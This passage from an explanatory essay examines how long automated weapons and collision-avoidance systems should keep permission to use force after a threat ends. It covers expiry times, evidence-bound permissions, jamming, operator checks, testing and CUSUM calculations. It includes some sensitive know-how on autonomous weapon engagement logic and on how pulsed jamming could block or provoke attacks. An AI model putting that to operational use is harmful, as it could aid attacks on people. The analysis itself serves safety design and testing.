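The opposite error, using force for too long, is worse for the people it is used against. Suppose 90 percent of alarms involve threats that last five seconds on average, and the rest involve threats that last 255 seconds on average. The overall average is still 30 seconds, but the probability that the threat is still present now falls below 90 percent after about half a second and reaches 60 percent by 2.9 seconds. A designer who knew only the overall average would let the system use force for more than five times as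 long as it should.

The system's own actions also change the probability that a threat remains. If a burst of fire destroys its target 70 percent of the time, a threat that was 99 percent certain before the burst is only about 30 percent certain afterwards. The gun would then need a new observation before firing again, even if its earlier permission to fire had not yet timed out.

Designers need data on how long each type of threat lasts, which may be scarce for rare attacks. When data is scarce, they could calculate when a threat estimate should expire under several plausible patterns of threat duration, and use the shortest expiry time for lethal force. This will sometimes block a justified response, so it suits weapons that can quickly reassess the threat.

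### A proposal to tie permission to evidence

An expiry time applies when no evidence arrives. Burak Oktenli, an independent researcher in Washington, has proposed rules for a weapon whose evidence fails and then partly recovers. His essay for the Modern War Institute at the US Military Academy reports no trials.

His example is a loitering munition, a weapon that circles while it searches for a target. Jamming cuts its data link and degrades its navigation and sensors, so the software correctly withdraws the weapon's permission to attack. Then the link briefly returns, or a track holds steady for a few seconds. If the software restores full permission as soon as one reading crosses a threshold, the weapon may attack while most of its evidence is still bad. An enemy could pause the jamming to cause this.

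Oktenli's rule is to "contract immediately, but recover deliberately". The software would withdraw permission as soon as a required piece of evidence failed, and restore it only after the evidence had stayed good for some time, an independent source had confirmed it, or an operator had given new input. Oktenli would also tie each permission to the evidence behind it, so that the permission would lapse if the target track, the navigation data, the sensor image or the version of the software's model changed before the weapon acted.

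The corrected guard robot follows a similar rule, because it may fire only while its latest images show a weapon. It is hard to specify which changes in the evidence should end a permission. If a camera takes ten images per second, a permission that lapsed with every new image would last only a tenth of a second, which would make it useless.

ACAS Xa already has a rule of this kind. Many aircraft broadcast their positions, but ACAS Xa uses a broadcast to advise a manoeuvre only while its own radio queries confirm it. If a check fails, the system relies on the queries instead, so a false position cannot by itself trigger a climb.

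Binding a permission to a record works only if the record is updated when the facts change. The targeting record for the school at Minab stayed the same while the site changed, so a permission bound to that record would have remained valid. An expiry date on the record would have forced someone to check again, even if no one had reported a change.

### The jamming objection

Oktenli raises the objection that an enemy who knows the rule could jam continuously and be safe from attack. He replies that leaving the permissions unchanged does not defeat the jamming but "simply converts uncertainty into permission". He proposes deciding before the mission what the weapon may still do when its evidence is degraded. It might lose permission to attack but still navigate, maintain a track or return to a set area. Or it might still be allowed to attack some kinds of target if several independent onboard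 sensors agreed.

That reduces the protection an enemy gains but does not remove it, because targets that require outside confirmation would stay safe for as long as the jamming lasted. Slow recovery also lets the enemy get this protection with less jamming. If the weapon needs ten straight seconds of good evidence to regain permission, an enemy who jams for half a second in every nine can block it indefinitely while transmitting only about 6 percent of the time. With instant recovery, the weapon would have permission for most of each nine-second cycle.

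Slow recovery therefore makes it harder for an enemy to provoke a wrongful attack but easier to prevent a justified one. That trade-off is probably good for a munition circling over a town, but it could be fatal for a ship relying on its last defence against missiles. Oktenli doesn't propose a single recovery time, and he accepts that a short-range defence under mass attack needs a different rule from a munition near civilians.

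### What to do when permission expires

A system also needs a default action for when its permission runs out, and no default is safe in every situation. A gun that holds fire because its radar has dropped out may let a missile through. A car braking hard for a pedestrian it can no longer detect may hit her if it releases the brakes, but may be hit from behind by a lorry if it keeps braking.

Asking a human takes time. The designers of TCAS allow a trained pilot five seconds to start responding to the first advice and 2.5 seconds to respond to a reversal, even though the pilot only has to follow an instruction. An operator who needs five seconds cannot renew a permission that lasts 2.9 seconds, so people have to choose the system's default in advance for threats this fast. A weapon that circles for hours usually leaves time to ask.

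Scaling back a response is often better than ending it. TCAS weakens "climb" to "level off" once the vertical gap is large enough, even though the aircraft have not yet passed each other. A gun can stop firing but stay aimed and keep tracking, so it can resume within a fraction of a second if the missile reappears. The expiry times in the table of actions have this effect, because permission to fire runs out first and permission to keep watching runs out last.

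The calculation should also include the danger of stopping. If a missile is about to hit a ship, missing the threat would do enormous harm, so the system should require a lower probability of threat to keep firing, and its permission to fire should last longer. The software can allow for this only if it updates its estimates of harm as the situation develops. Otherwise, a threshold that suits a distant contact will stop the gun too early against a close one.

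### When the operator sees the same stale display

A person who approves a renewal adds an independent check only if they have evidence the software lacks. Suppose a missile falls into the sea and the tracker keeps projecting its path for five seconds without new detections. The operator's screen still shows a missile with a plausible course and speed, and the operator approves another burst. The log then contains confirmations from both the software and the operator, but both depend on the same last detection.

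The display could show how long ago the sensor last detected the object, and could draw predicted positions differently from measured ones. The operator would then know when to doubt the track, but would need a separate source to find out whether the missile was still there.

An operator who is supposed to catch a machine's mistakes needs separate information and also has to know what the machine is currently doing. At Überlingen, the controller was independent of TCAS but did not know what advisory it had issued, and he gave an instruction that contradicted it.

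Testers could measure whether the operator's check works by freezing the display in half of the runs at the moment the threat ends, then comparing how often operators approve further force. If operators approve it equally often with a frozen display and a current one, they are not detecting that the threat has ended.

### Removing the threat midway through a test

An ordinary test, in which the threat is either present throughout or absent throughout, cannot reveal a response that lasts too long, so testers have to end the threat while the system is responding to it. They can run each scenario twice, once with the threat ending at a random moment and once with it hidden from view at that same moment and reappearing later. The first run measures the release delay. The second tests for a *false release*, in which the system stops responding to a threat that is still there. Without the second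 run, a system that stopped responding at the first missed detection would score best.

Evaluations of TCAS use pairs of this kind. Zeitlin and colleagues describe simulating the same encounters with and without TCAS, which separates the near-collisions it prevents from those it causes.

Tests should end the threat in different ways, because each one tests a different part of the system. A missile might break up, an armed man might drop his weapon but stay where he is, or a message might withdraw the original report. Testers should also record when the sensor data, the threat state, the permission and the gun each change. With the original guard robot, they could use these records to trace the fault to the state machine rather than the camera.

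### Measuring the trade-off with CUSUM

The cumulative sum, or *CUSUM*, is a standard method of detecting a change in a stream of noisy readings. The statistician E. S. Page introduced it in 1954 for inspecting industrial output. Each reading gets a score, the logarithm of how much more probable that reading is after the change than before it. The running total is

S_new = max(0, S_old + score)

and the method signals a change when S reaches a limit. Resetting negative totals to zero keeps a long period of strong evidence for the threat from delaying the response to its end. OctoMap limits its stored values for the same reason.

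Suppose a sensor scans ten times per second, detects a real threat in 90 percent of scans, and still reports one in 10 percent of scans after the threat has gone. A miss is then nine times as probable if the threat has gone, and a detection is nine times as probable if it is still there. Because a miss and a detection are equally strong evidence in opposite directions, the system can keep a count that rises by one for each miss and falls by one for each detection, but never goes below zero. The system releases when the count reaches its limit. The table gives calculated averages for a count that starts at zero, assuming that scans are independent.

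| Count required for release | Release delay after the threat ends | Time until a false release if it has not ended |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.11 seconds | 1 second |
| 2 | 0.23 seconds | 11 seconds |
| 3 | 0.36 seconds | 1.7 minutes |
| 4 | 0.48 seconds | 15 minutes |
| 5 | 0.61 seconds | 2.3 hours |
| 6 | 0.73 seconds | 21 hours |

Each extra step adds about an eighth of a second to the release delay and cuts the rate of false releases to roughly a ninth. A manufacturer could therefore make either the delay or the false-release rate look excellent by letting the other get worse, so buyers should ask for both at several settings.

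The independence assumption makes these figures too favourable. A threat that passes behind a pillar for one second produces ten misses in a row, and the system would release it at every setting in the table. Raising the limit to 11 would usually prevent this, but the average release delay would grow to about 1.4 seconds. Requiring 11 consecutive misses would be slower still, at 2.2 seconds on average, because every false detection would restart the count.

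If a system can detect that the pillar is blocking its view, it can avoid the longer delay by not counting those scans. It then also needs an expiry time, because CUSUM gets no evidence that the threat has gone while the view is blocked, and the system would otherwise keep its permission for that whole time.

Rare false releases are hard to measure. Testers need about 3,000 runs without a false release to show with 95 percent confidence that they happen in fewer than one run in 1,000. That many runs is practical in simulation, but field trials will have to be smaller and should concentrate on what simulations represent badly, such as smoke, debris and people.

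### Existing standards and trials

The International Civil Aviation Organization requires collision avoidance systems to monitor whether their own aircraft is following their advice, and to drop the assumption of compliance when it isn't. MIT Lincoln Laboratory tested the decision logic of TCAS in simulations designed to expose its limits.

The choice of simulated pilots matters in such tests. When EUROCONTROL compared ACAS Xa with version 7.1, it used a standard model of how pilots respond in all three sets of encounters. Such a model is useful for comparing two systems under equal conditions, but the fault behind Überlingen shows up only when somebody disregards the advice. Zeitlin and colleagues therefore also simulated pilots who ignored the advice and pilots who reacted slowly.

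For weapons, Oktenli cites a Pentagon test manual that calls for trials with electronic attack, misleading inputs and degraded systems. He argues that the manual does not yet explicitly require testers to record what the software is permitted to do at each moment. He proposes that they plot these permissions throughout a simulated attack and check whether any return too early, or whether pulsed jamming can switch them on and off.

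Testing also has to continue after a system enters service. EUROCONTROL's specialists predicted problems with the reversal logic, and their concern led to a monitoring programme in Europe. Monitoring uncovered most of the 12 incidents known when Zeitlin and colleagues wrote, and every programme that looked for such incidents found some. Most had ended without an accident, so nobody would have investigated them without monitoring. Weapons and security systems could similarly record every response that continued after its threat had ended, including the many in which the extra seconds did no harm.
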